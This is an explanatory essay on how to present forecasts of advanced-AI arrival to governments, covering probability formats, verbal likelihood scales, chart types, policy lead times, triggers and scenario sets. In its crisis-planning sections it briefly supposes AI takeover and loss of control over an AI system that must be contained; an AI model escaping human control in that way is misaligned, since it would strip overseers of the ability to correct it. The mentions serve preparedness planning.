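Fixed dates are also the easiest format to score. In January 2029, anyone can check the 16% forecast against whether AI has arrived. A common method squares the gap between the forecast and the result, counting arrival as 1 and no arrival as 0, so lower scores are better. If AI hasn't arrived, the example forecast scores 0.16², or about 0.03, and a rival who said 60% scores 0.36. If it has arrived, the example forecast scores 0.71 and the rival scores 0.16. One result can't establish who is the better forecaster, but it provides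 some evidence years before anyone could judge a median of 2034. Even if AI arrived in 2040, missing that median by six years would be quite ordinary on this distribution.

Whoever picks the dates can slant the impression this format gives. An advocate of urgent action can quote a 40% chance that advanced AI will arrive within five years, while an opponent can quote an 84% chance that it won't arrive within two. Using the same dates in every briefing helps prevent this. Listeners may also mistake the figures for separate chances and wonder why they add up to more than 100%. The wording "has arrived by" helps show that each figure includes the earlier ones.

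The briefer may also have to calculate the figures, because many forecasters publish only two or three percentiles. Estimating the chance for another date then requires fitting a curve through them. Adamczewski found that the curves in earlier analyses of the researcher survey sometimes fit poorly. One respondent gave automation a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%, which removed almost all of that person's doubt. A briefer should check that the curve reproduces the forecaster's own numbers, particularly the last one.

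### Which numbers to give

Four numbers are enough for most policy audiences. In the example distribution, advanced AI has a 16% chance of arriving within two years, a 40% chance within five, a 60% chance within ten, and a 10% chance of never arriving. The remaining 30% is the chance that it arrives more than ten years from now. If there is room for only three numbers, the five-year figure is the one to drop, because the other three still cover the early risk, the late tail and the chance that AI never arrives.

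No experiment has tested this set of numbers against the alternatives with officials reading an AI timeline. The case for it is that it leaves them less to guess than a median or an interval does.

For some decisions, the end of a presidential term or the lead time of a law may be a more useful horizon than a round number of years. A government planning pensions or power stations should also have the 20-year figure.

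If being caught unprepared would be much worse than preparing too soon, the 10% date should come first. The US National Hurricane Center does this for storms. Its *Arrival of Tropical-Storm-Force Winds Graphics* explains that many decision-makers used to infer a single arrival time from the center's forecasts and risked running out of time to prepare if a storm sped up. The center now simulates 1,000 plausible versions of each storm. Its main map shows the time before which a place has no more than a 10% chance of dangerous winds, and a second map shows the 50% time. Users can also see how likely the winds are to arrive at all within five days.

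For the example distribution, the 10% date is mid-2028. A briefer should always state the 10% with the date, or the date will become another named year. They should also avoid calling the 50% date the "most likely arrival time", as the hurricane centre does, because the example distribution's median is 2034 but its most likely year is 2028.

If a forecaster hasn't given separate probabilities for late arrival and no arrival, the briefer should combine them in the last number, such as "a 40% chance that it takes more than ten years or never happens", rather than invent a split.

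The dates also have to fit the forecast. Someone who thinks the milestone will probably arrive in 2027 might give it an 80% chance within two years, but policymakers couldn't tell from that figure alone whether to expect it in three months or twenty. Such a forecast needs early dates six months or a year apart. If more than half the probability falls between two neighbouring dates, the briefer should add another date between them.

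## Put the forecast into words and charts

A forecast such as "16% within two years, 40% within five" reaches a minister in a sentence or a chart. Many institutions replace the percentages with words, and readers disagree widely about what those words mean.

### What readers understand by "likely"

In March 1951 an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the planning staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

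A team drafting an AI briefing could easily agree to call advanced AI "a serious possibility by 2030" while privately disagreeing about whether it is probable. The simplest precaution is for each person to write down a percentage before anyone proposes a phrase.

Modern readers differ just as much. In an online quiz that Kucharski describes in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, more than 5,000 people gave a percentage for each of 19 phrases. In *Tidy Tuesday*, Thimons (2026) calculated how far apart their answers were.

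| Phrase | Median answer | Range containing the middle 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 20% | 5–30% |
| Could happen | 40% | 15–60% |
| About even | 50% | 50% |
| Realistic possibility | 60% | 25–80% |
| Likely | 75% | 60–85% |
| Almost certain | 95% | 90–99% |

People agree on what phrases for even odds and near-certainty mean, but much less on the phrases in between. "Realistic possibility" produced the widest disagreement of the 19 phrases. The participants were volunteers, mostly well-educated native English speakers, so these figures may not hold for every audience. But many officials have a similar background, and there is little reason to think they would agree much more.

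### Three official scales

Some institutions have tried to solve the problem by giving each probability phrase a fixed numerical range. American intelligence analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). British analysts use the "probability yardstick" in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has its own scale.

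| US intelligence | UK intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: up to 5% | Exceptionally unlikely: under 1% |
| Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% | Very unlikely: under 10% |
| Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% | Unlikely: under 33% |
| Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40% to just under 50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
| Likely: 55–80% | Likely: 55–75% | Likely: over 66% |
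| Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% | Very likely: over 90% |
| Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95–100% | Virtually certain: over 99% |

The same AI forecast can get a different label on each of these scales. In the example distribution, advanced AI has a 40% chance of arriving by January 2032. An American analyst would have to call that "unlikely", a British analyst would call it "a realistic possibility", and a climate scientist would call it "about as likely as not". An official who read all three descriptions would reasonably think the forecasters disagreed.

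The bands are also too wide to show how the chance of arrival changes from year to year. The example distribution gives a 25% chance of arrival by January 2030 and 40% by January 2032. Both are "unlikely" on the American scale, so a briefing in words alone would not show that the chance rises by more than half between those dates. The British scale, taken strictly, has no term for 50%, so it can't describe a median.

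The UK government chose its terms and bands to match an average reader's understanding as closely as possible. The match is fairly good for "likely". But the typical person in Kucharski's quiz took "realistic possibility" to mean 60%, above its official band, and "unlikely" to mean 20%, below its band. If an analyst follows the official bands and calls a 30% chance of AGI "unlikely", many readers will think the chance is smaller than that.

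The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence forbids analysts to put a likelihood and a level of confidence in the same sentence, a rule well worth copying. Likelihood describes the event, while confidence describes the evidence and reasoning behind the judgement. "We have low confidence that AGI is likely by 2037" could mean that the chance is low or that the evidence is thin. Splitting it into two sentences removes the ambiguity: "There is a 60% chance of AGI by January 2037. The evidence for this estimate is thin."

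Analysts may not use a scale even when they have one. A former analyst who has written and edited thousands of assessments recalls in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage used the American framework. This is one person's experience, offered as part of an argument for changing the scale, but it suggests that officials can't assume "likely" in a document has its official meaning.

### Words, numbers or both

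Psychologists have tested whether readers understand the official scales, mostly with the IPCC's. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009), 223 people at an American university read sentences from the panel's 2007 report and estimated the probabilities they were meant to convey. Some could consult a table of the official meanings. The panel defines "very likely" as a probability above 90%, but only 6% of the people with the table, and 3% of those without it, gave a range wholly above 90%.

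Budescu, Por and colleagues report a later, much larger experiment in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, with almost 11,000 usable responses in 17 languages across 24 countries. In every sample, people took the statements to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the scientists intended (Budescu 2016, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*). Printing the numerical range next to each phrase brought their answers closer to the official meaning and made them more alike across languages, which would matter for a forecast going to several governments.

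Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, ran a similar test of the American intelligence scale with 924 members of the public, over half of them Australian. For each of eight statements from intelligence reports, participants gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability the writer meant.

| What readers saw | Average overlap with the official band | Best estimates inside the official band |
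|---|---|---|
| Words alone | 32% | 59% |
| Words, with a link to a table of meanings | 39% | 64% |
| Words, with numbers when the cursor was over them | 40% | 65% |
| Words, with numbers in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The link did little good, partly because fewer than half the people who had it clicked on it. A glossary at the back of a ministerial briefing would probably do no better, because ministers are busier than volunteers in an experiment and nobody checks whether they read to the end.

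Numbers alone seem to work about as well as numbers with words. On NATO's scale, "likely" means 60–90% and "unlikely" means 10–40%. When readers saw only the word, 40% of their best estimates fell in the right band. When they saw the band, 69% did, with or without the word. More than a third of those who saw only a word answered almost exactly 50%, whichever word it was. Some may have meant "I don't know", but a minister who took "unlikely by 2029" to mean a 50% chance would plan very differently from one who took it to mean one chance in six.

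Budescu recommends always giving both words and numbers, because some readers prefer one and some the other. He would also let authors print a narrower range than the official one when the evidence justifies it. For an AI timeline, the percentage should come first and the words are optional. If a department's house style requires them, "a 40% chance (a realistic possibility)" meets the requirement and is hard to misread.

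A Canadian intelligence unit printed odds beside its judgements, such as "very unlikely (1/10)". According to the man who promoted the change, whose account Wintle and colleagues relate, analysts objected at first because they feared that numbers would look scientific, but they got used to the practice over an eight-year trial. He also reported that the numbers drew more attention to the judgements.

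*Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2024) reports two experiments in which people strategically chose words over numbers when they wanted to persuade. In one of them, academic researchers were communicating with government policymakers. An official who hears that AGI is "very plausible this decade" should therefore ask for a percentage, particularly if the speaker is seeking money or a new law.

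*Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found that verbal probabilities conveyed an implicit recommendation more clearly than they conveyed the probability, while numbers conveyed the probability more clearly than a recommendation. Some ministers will want a recommendation, but it is better to give it in a separate sentence so that they can disagree with it and still accept the odds.

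### "Could arrive by 2030" and "expected by 2030"

These two phrases appear often in coverage of AI, and a hurried writer may swap them. At about the time of Kent's essay, Wark asked 240 intelligence analysts what percentages they attached to such expressions, and reported the results in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*. A shorter version of the survey went to policy staff in the White House, State Department and Pentagon, and 63 replied. The analysts' most common answers were 50% for "could", 60% for "could be expected", 80% for "expect" and 100% for "will".

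By those readings, a sub-editor who changes "could arrive by 2030" to "expected by 2030" raises the implied chance by 30 percentage points. In the example distribution, the chance of arrival by the end of 2030 is 33%, so "expected" would be badly wrong. "Could" is accurate but nearly useless, because it would be equally true at a chance of 5% or 95%. Even in Wark's survey, only 60% of analysts were within ten points of the most common answer.

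"Expected" has two other meanings that cause confusion. To a statistician, the expected date is the mean, which is spring 2039 in the example distribution, assuming AI arrives at all. In everyday English, something "expected by 2030" is late if it hasn't arrived by then.

Words like "could" and "uncertain" also affect whether readers focus on an event happening or not happening. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when its effectiveness was described as "some possibility" as when it was described as "quite uncertain", although other people gave the two phrases the same probability. "AGI could arrive by 2030" and "it is uncertain whether AGI will arrive by 2030" may also describe the same forecast, but the first sounds like a warning and the second like a reason to wait.

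Negative phrases need extra care. In the same research, best estimates for "unlikely" varied considerably more from person to person than those for "likely". Kent warned readers that "unlikely" still left about a one-in-four chance that the event would happen. For a government, a one-in-four chance of AI that matches top experts may be the most important fact in the briefing.

The date can be vague too. "By 2030" may mean before 2030 begins or before it ends. In the example distribution, the chance of arrival is 25% on the first reading and 33% on the second. "In the next few years" is even vaguer. Answers from Wark's respondents included two to three years (19%), two to four (30%) and two to five (34%). In the example distribution, the chance of arrival is 25% within three years and 40% within five.

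### Sentences that hold up

A clear sentence names the event and gives one date and one percentage. For the example distribution, a briefer could write:

*There is a 40% chance that AI able to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks will exist by 1 January 2032, and a 60% chance that it will not.*

Giving both halves of the forecast takes a few more words, but it stops the briefer from steering the reader towards one of them. It also makes the statement harder to shorten to "AI by 2032".

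Some audiences find counts easier to picture than percentages, so a briefer can express a 40% chance as "Of 100 equally likely futures, AI has arrived by January 2032 in 40." The briefer should use the same total throughout, because few people can compare "one in six" with "two in five" at a glance, while 16 in 100 and 40 in 100 are easy to compare. The word "futures" must also stay, because a listener who hears only "40 out of 100" may take it as a measure of expert disagreement, with 40 of 100 experts predicting AI by 2032.

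The chance of no arrival needs its own sentence, which should distinguish "never" from "not within the period considered". The example distribution gives a 10% chance that AI never reaches the milestone and a 12% chance that it hasn't done so by 2100. The gap is small here but could be large for a forecast that stops at 2050. A suitable sentence is "There is a 10% chance that AI never reaches this level." Writing "It may never happen" instead would leave readers to choose their own number, and Kucharski's quiz suggests that their numbers would vary widely. The median reading of "may happen" in the quiz was 40%.

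### Reading four kinds of chart

A chart can show a whole timeline at once, but some charts are much harder to read than others. An official might want to know the chance that advanced AI will have arrived by January 2032, which is 40% in the example distribution.

On a *density curve*, the usual humped shape, the height shows how concentrated the probability is around each date. To answer the question, the official has to judge what share of the area under the curve lies to the left of 2032. Most people can't do this by eye, and the peak draws their attention instead. In the example distribution, the peak is in mid-2028. The curve is only about two fifths as high at the median in early 2034, so the half of the probability after the median looks less important than the half before it. Ibrekk and Morgan found that people tended to take the peak of an unmarked curve for the mean, and officials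 could misread a curve of this shape in the same way.

A density curve also has no natural place for "never". The area under the example curve is 90%, but it looks the same as a curve whose area is 100%. If the designer ends the axis at January 2050, the chart leaves out 22% of the forecast, counting both late arrival and no arrival, and readers can't tell that it is missing.

A *cumulative curve* shows the chance that AI has arrived by each date. To read the chance for 2032, the official finds that year on the horizontal axis, goes up to the curve and then across to 40%. Starting at 50%, going across to the curve and then down gives the median date. The curve levels off at 90%, and the gap below 100% is the 10% chance that AI does not arrive.

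Most charts about AI show a capability or a sum of money going up, so an official who glances at this one could misread it as showing AI improving quickly until the mid-2030s and then slowing down. Labelling the vertical axis "chance that it has arrived" helps, and so does shading the gap at the top and writing "never: 10%" in it. The most likely year is hard to find because it is where the curve is steepest, but a policy briefing doesn't much need it.

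A *fan chart* shows a quantity over time, with shaded bands that widen into the future. It suits something that has a value every month, such as inflation. The arrival of advanced AI is a single event, so the designer must plot something else, such as the length of tasks AI can complete, and mark the level that counts as arrival.

The official then has to find the marked level, follow it across the chart and see when the edge of each band crosses it, which is the hardest step. If the top edge of the fan is the 90th percentile of AI capability, it crosses the level on the date when the chance of arrival is 10%, not 90%, because only a tenth of the possible paths are that high by then. Few ministers would work this out, and many would follow the central line to a single date. If AI may never arrive, some edges never cross the level.

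Readers can also mistake a narrow shaded band for agreement among experts, as with the earlier charts of the AI researcher survey. A fan chart of AI progress is useful to people checking a model but a poor way to tell a legislator when something may happen.

A *quantile dot plot* divides the distribution into equally likely parts and draws each part as a dot. To find the chance of arrival before 2032, an official counts the dots before that year and divides by the total. With 20 dots, each one represents a 5% chance, so eight dots make 40%.

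### One chart for a lopsided timeline

Dots suit an AI timeline well because "never" can have its own row. To make the chart, the briefer orders the possible outcomes from the earliest arrival to no arrival, divides them into 20 equally likely parts and places one dot at the middle of each. For the example distribution, the first dot falls in August 2027, the eighth in August 2031 and the eighteenth in 2086. The last two are "never".

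An evenly spaced axis running to 2086 would squeeze the first eight dots into less than a tenth of its width. The most urgent decisions depend on those dates, so it is better to group the dots by period.

**When might AI match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks?**

| Period | Each dot is 1 chance in 20 | Arrived by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | ● ● ● | 3 in 20 |
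| 2029–2031 | ● ● ● ● ● | 8 in 20 |
| 2032–2036 | ● ● ● ● | 12 in 20 |
| 2037–2046 | ● ● ● | 15 in 20 |
| 2047 or later | ● ● ● | 18 in 20 |
| Never | ○ ○ | – |

The right-hand column gives the total chance by each date, so readers don't have to add up the rows. The hollow dots distinguish "never" from the time periods. The chart also works in black and white or in an email, and it can be read aloud: "Picture 20 equally likely futures. In three of them, AI arrives before 2029."

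Grouping years makes single years harder to compare, because the periods differ in length. The row for 2037–2046 has as many dots as the row for 2027–2028 but covers five times as many years, so each of its years is about a fifth as likely. An official interested in single years would need a different chart, but the running total matters more to someone asking whether a law will be ready in time.

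Goldstein and Rothschild's experiment with virtual balls gives this format some support, although its participants drew a distribution from memory, which isn't the same as reading someone else's. The climate experiment by Bosetti and colleagues is less encouraging because its dots gave no advantage at the extreme end of the forecast.

In that experiment, each dot represented a climate model. An official who has seen such charts may assume that each dot here represents an expert or a computer model, and read "3 in 20" as three outlying forecasts outweighed by the other 17. The heading "each dot is 1 chance in 20" should prevent this, and a presenter should also read it aloud.

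Each of the twenty dots stands for a 5% chance, so the chart can't show smaller differences. It rounds the forecast's 16% chance of arrival by January 2029 to 15%, which hardly matters when the forecast is a matter of judgement. But rounding can mislead readers about very unlikely outcomes. If a forecaster gave a 2% chance of no arrival, the "never" row would be empty and readers would think that outcome was impossible. The briefer should then print "never: 2%" in the row.

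## Tie the odds to decisions and their lead times

Ministers decide on laws, budgets and staff, all of which take time to have an effect. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely one is, and want governments to prepare for AGI the same way. For each measure, it is useful to ask what must be ready and by when.

### Odds by term of office

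A briefer can start by dividing the forecast into periods that the audience already uses for planning. In his essay for Forethought, Ord divided Kokotajlo's January 2026 forecast by US presidential term. The next term was the most likely, at 35%, compared with 28% for the current one. But Ord warns against planning only for the next term, because that would ignore almost two thirds of the probability.

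Forecasters can also give the odds for other calendars. In the example distribution, advanced AI has a 47% chance of arriving during the European Union's next seven-year budget (2028 to 2034).

The drawback is that a president who hears "28% in your term" may leave preparing for the other 72% to their successors. But the next president will inherit the laws and agencies the current one sets up. Anything that takes four years and must be ready by January 2029 had to begin by January 2025.

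### How long the measure takes

The *lead time* of a measure is the time between deciding on it and having it in force. Suppose it takes five years to draft and pass a bill creating an AI regulator, hire its staff and write its rules. If work begins in January 2027, the example distribution gives a 40% chance that advanced AI arrives before the regulator is ready. If work begins two years later, the chance is 50%.

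| Lead time | Chance of being too late if begun in January 2027 | Chance of being too late if begun in January 2029 | Added by the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6% | 25% | 19 points |
| 2 years | 16% | 33% | 17 points |
| 5 years | 40% | 50% | 10 points |
| 10 years | 60% | 65% | 5 points |

The delay does the most damage to the quickest measures, because this forecast puts a lot of probability on the next few years and only quick measures can be ready that soon. Officials may well assume instead that a one-year job can safely wait because it is short.

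A minister can also choose an acceptable risk and work back to a start date. If that risk is a 25% chance of being too late, the regulator must be in force by January 2030. Setting it up takes five years, so work should have begun in January 2025. The minister can then accept more risk, find a way to shorten the five years, or put something weaker in place sooner.

Lead times are also forecasts, and they are often optimistic. If setting up the regulator takes seven years instead of five, the chance of being too late is 50% even if work starts immediately.

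### What the odds leave out

Whether the government should begin depends on the 40% chance of being too late, but also on the drawbacks of acting early, how much harm being late would do, and whether it can reverse the step.

Starting the regulator in January 2027 instead of January 2029 makes a difference only if AI arrives between January 2032 and January 2034, when the early version would be ready and the late one would not. The chance of that is about 10%. If the regulator would prevent £3 billion of harm, the earlier start is worth £300 million on average, and the government should start early if the extra cost is lower than that. If it would prevent only £300 million of harm, the earlier start is worth £30 million. Two ministers who accept the same forecast can therefore reasonably disagree about when to start if they expect the regulator to prevent different amounts of harm.

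This treats a late regulator as worthless, but even a half-built agency with trained staff would usually be of some use. It also assumes the regulator would work. Sarma and colleagues think officials underuse forecasts partly because knowing an event has a 20% chance gives them little idea whether their own actions would change it.

Reversible steps need less justification. If AI comes late, a government can stop drafting a bill or move trained inspectors to other work, and it will have lost little. It can't easily undo a ban that has driven companies abroad. Some measures can also wait for evidence. Sarma and colleagues suggest that workforce programmes respond to job losses as they appear, while investment in innovation continues whatever the timeline.

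### Two errors to expect from ministers

Ord expects that when many ministers hear the date is very uncertain, they will pick whichever timeline suits them, since the experts haven't ruled it out. He compares them to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but carries on as if it won't because the experts consider that credible too.

This is Ord's expectation, not a finding, but it fits the evidence that aid officials accepted welcome results more readily. A briefer can make this error less likely by asking what the minister's plan would achieve if AI arrived in this term, in the next one, or much later. If the plan would achieve something in only one of those cases, it depends on AI arriving in that period.

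The other error is to wait until the uncertainty clears. Ord thinks it probably won't clear until the events are upon us, when only the bluntest responses will be left. The example distribution shows how waiting can go on indefinitely. Suppose a minister postpones the five-year regulator until January 2029 and AI hasn't arrived by then. The chance that it arrives within the following five years is

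(50% − 16%) / (100% − 16%) = 40%

which is exactly the chance the minister faced in January 2027. Unless other evidence has changed the forecast, two years of waiting have made the decision no easier, and the argument for waiting is as good as it was before. The minister has also run a 16% risk of AI arriving in the meantime.

### Scenario sets and the odds they omit

Some institutions describe several possible futures without giving probabilities. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, sets out four. If progress stalls, AI in 2030 can do tasks that take people hours, but needs a lot of human help. If it slows, AI is a useful assistant for well-defined tasks. If it continues, AI can do many professional tasks that take a person a month. If it accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work.

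In March 2025, the OECD's expert group planned to assess the relative likelihood of each scenario, according to a meeting summary (OECD, 2025). But the final paper assigns no probabilities, on the grounds that the uncertainty is too great. Hobbs and colleagues do mention that the experts they consulted expected performance in line with the two middle scenarios, though all of them thought a wide range was plausible. An official who sees only the list of four scenarios would miss what the experts expected.

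Bengio, Clare and colleagues use the same four scenarios in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) and call them all plausible. They also cite a few probabilities from other sources. In one pilot study, AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that six years of AI progress would happen in two within the next few years, while superforecasters gave 8%. These figures don't correspond to any one scenario, so readers can't use them to weight the four scenarios.

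The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures and treats their likelihood as out of scope. Progress slows in two of them, continues in two and takes off in one. This doesn't mean that take-off has a one-in-five chance, though officials may read it that way. In the take-off scenario, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. The example distribution gives a similar milestone a 33% chance by the end of 2030, and Kokotajlo's January forecast gave it about 50%.

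Counting fails because designers choose the mix of scenarios to suit their purpose. For the previous British set, experts voted for the five futures they found most diverse and informative. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* says its designers deliberately left out any largely benign future. The 2026 set adds a more cheerful scenario for balance, which doesn't mean that a good outcome has become more likely.

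Choosing scenarios involves a judgement about likelihood, even when no numbers are attached. The first scenario in the OECD set is a plateau at roughly the level AI had reached in October 2025. The British set, published four months after the OECD paper, has no plateau, and even in its slowest futures AI is substantially more capable than in 2026. AI has already passed the OECD's plateau, so anyone using that set now should revise the first scenario.

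Calling four futures "all plausible" could mean that each has a 25% chance, or that one has an 85% chance and the other three have 5% each. Leaving out the probabilities makes it easier for a minister to pick a favourite. Scenarios can include probabilities, though, and the appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* has a chapter on the probabilities of its three projections. Scenarios are better than a curve for working out what a department would have to do, so a briefer could use the British narratives for that and print a forecaster's odds beside each trajectory.

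### Testing a plan across many futures

*Robust decision making* means testing policies against many futures and choosing one that does acceptably well in most of them, rather than the one that does best in the most likely future. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to AI emergencies.

They argue that governments usually rank risks by likelihood and impact, then prepare for the top of the list. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but Britain didn't prepare for a disease like COVID-19, which people could spread without symptoms. Britain's national security assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away. In the example distribution, that cutoff excludes 84% of the probability. A measure that takes five years to put in place would need to start well before the assessment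 included the risk.

Mengesha and colleagues took four kinds of AI crisis, such as loss of control over an AI system and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each kind, they chose three yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intended the harm, and looked for a published scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. They then rated actions a government might need to take, such as containing an AI system already in use, against every scenario. The ratings covered whether the action would help, whether a government could do it without preparation, whether anything could replace it, and what harm it might cause.

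A government can then apply whichever rule it prefers. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under most of the rules. If that holds up, a government could start on those actions before it agrees on the odds or on how much risk to accept. But under a rule that counted only actions able to stop a crisis, mobilising institutions helped in 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems in use helped in 32%. The trial covered only 13 of 65 possible actions, with at most two ratings each, and the researchers consider the ranking tentative.

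The method's main weakness is that it still weights the scenarios, even though it states no probabilities. If every scenario counts equally, whoever chooses the scenarios decides the weights. Twelve of the fifteen scenarios in an American emergency planning set concerned terrorism, which skewed the list of needs drawn from it towards terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues admit that their list has the same problem. When several scenarios fitted a combination, they chose the more severe one, and their list fits the British take-off future better than the slow one. An action that looks robust across their list may therefore be useful mostly in a fast and dangerous future.

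A sensible check is to rank the options twice, once with equal weights and once with a forecaster's odds. If the same option ranks first both times, the odds matter little to the choice. If not, the minister needs to know that the decision depends on the forecast.

A simpler test doesn't require a list of possible futures. *Stress-testing university AI governance* (2026) describes a method that raises AI's capability step by step until a university's written policies no longer give a complete response. A department could test its own powers the same way. The capability at which those powers fail is a good milestone to ask forecasters about, because the department has to be ready for it.

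Robust decision making also doesn't show a government when to act. Mengesha and colleagues say their method identifies which capabilities a state should have, but not when to invest in them.

### Triggers agreed in advance

A *trigger* is an observable event that starts an action or a review the government has already agreed on. Two examples from Sarma and colleagues are AI completing multi-week software projects without human help and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to rethink plans that assume a late arrival. Triggers are attractive because people who disagree about the date can still agree on what to do if a specific event happens.

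Triggers fail if they go off too late. The Government Office for Science cites the evaluator METR's measurements of how long a software task AI can complete about half the time. That length rose from about 4 minutes of human work in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling roughly every three months. At that pace it would have reached 80 hours, or two working weeks, in about October 2026. A government that adopted a two-week trigger in April 2026, when Sarma and colleagues published their advice, would have had about six months' notice. If it had waited for the trigger before starting a five-year measure, the measure would not be ready until late 2031.

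Triggers therefore suit the quick part of a policy. A government can pass a law now that gives it emergency powers, train the people who would use them, and use a trigger only to activate the powers. If the slow part can't be done in advance, the trigger's threshold has to be low enough to leave time for it, which means accepting more false alarms.

People may also disagree about whether the event has happened, as they did over Huang's and Brockman's announcements, so "when AGI arrives" would not work as a trigger. Even a test score can mislead, because companies may train their systems to do well on a well-known test. The share of AI research done by AI is more informative, but the companies are best placed to measure it, and Sarma and colleagues expect some to be reluctant to disclose it.

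Whoever sets a trigger may also decide not to act on it. AI companies have published their own thresholds, and Mengesha and colleagues note that Anthropic's current policy makes any slowdown depend on its rivals taking verifiable measures. When a government sets a trigger, it should specify who measures the indicator, who declares that the trigger has been met, and what happens next unless a minister stops it.

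### Should early arrival count for more than its odds?

Governments can't prepare equally for every date, so they must decide how to divide their effort. Ord favours a portfolio, with some work aimed at early arrival and some at late. He thinks it should lean towards early arrival more than the probabilities alone would justify, because the world will be least prepared then. He strongly recommends that governments do more of this.

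Ord worries that AI safety specialists may have gone beyond hedging against an early date and be betting on one. Founding a research field or training students takes years but can bring enormous benefits. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact, and he gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving before then. The book therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. He also warns that by 2035 there may be different leading companies, a different US administration and a stronger Chinese chip industry, so plans that depend on today's politics may not last.

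Some readers replied that most people should still concentrate on early arrival because they have more leverage there. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, defines leverage as the expected impact of a strategy if a given timeline turns out to be right. The weight a timeline deserves is then

weight = probability × leverage

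In the example distribution, advanced AI has a 16% chance of arriving within two years and a 20% chance of arriving in five to ten years. If a pound spent on preparation does twice as much good in the early case, doubling that case's 16 gives weights of 32 and 20, so the early case deserves more money despite being less likely.

Delaney's *What timelines to act on* lists reasons to expect work to have more leverage if advanced AI arrives early. Fewer people will have worked on the problem by then, so each one's contribution matters more. The near future is easier to predict, and someone who prepares for an early date can usually switch to longer plans later, while the reverse is harder. Other reasons favor planning for a later date. Some agreements take many years to negotiate, and junior people will have more influence later in their careers. Delaney finds the case for planning for early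 arrival somewhat stronger and suggests planning around the 30th percentile.

In the example distribution, the 30th percentile falls in summer 2030, three and a half years before the median. It is a reasonable rough guide to emphasis, but a department that adopted it as its planning date would again be planning around a single year. Delaney calls the suggestion very simplistic and says that, in theory, people should weigh the effect of their actions across all timelines.

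In what they call a rough note for Forethought, MacAskill and Taylor conclude that the timeline on which people have most leverage depends on the resource they bring and the problem they work on. For reducing the risk of an AI takeover, researchers and policymakers who can start immediately probably have most leverage if AI research becomes fully automated within a few years. Funders probably have more if it takes closer to ten years, because it is hard to spend billions well in a hurry. Work on other problems, such as preventing extreme concentration of power, probably has most leverage if full automation takes longer than ten years. These comparisons rest on guesses about how good the future would be in each case.

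For a government, much of the dispute comes down to lead times. A regulator that takes five years to set up can help very little if AI arrives in two, however urgent that case is, while emergency powers that take one year to pass could help a great deal. A minister choosing among quick measures should therefore give early arrival more weight than its probability alone would suggest, but early arrival is a poor reason to cancel slow measures. In the example distribution, a five-year measure begun now still has a 50% chance of being ready before AI arrives, and there is a further 10% chance that AI never arrives.

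## Report a changed forecast, and a named year that passes

Any plan tied to a forecast needs a way to handle changes to that forecast. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later during 2025 and earlier during 2026, and each change was easy to misreport.

### Later dates, then earlier ones

The group forecasts several milestones, and readers need to track each one separately to understand the changes. *Automated Coder* is AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Superhuman AI Researcher* is a harder milestone, reached when the company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. For AGI, the group uses TED-AI, meaning AI that matches top experts.

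| Period | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to January 2026 | AGI | 2028 to December 2030 | 2031 to January 2035 |
| January to April 2026 | AGI | About 1½ years earlier | About 1½ years earlier |
| January to April 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 to mid-2028 | 2032 to mid-2030 |
| April to August 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 to November 2027 | Mid-2030 to January 2030 |

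The dates moved later partly because the AI Futures Project rebuilt its model. In December 2025, it reported that the new version's date for full coding automation was three to five years later than the old one's, in large part because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up AI research less before coding was fully automated.

By April 2026 coding systems had improved faster than the group expected. Kokotajlo had thought that the length of coding tasks AI can complete was doubling every 5.5 months, and he shortened that to four months. A new Anthropic model also impressed him enough that he lowered his estimate of what full automation requires, from AI that can handle tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one year.

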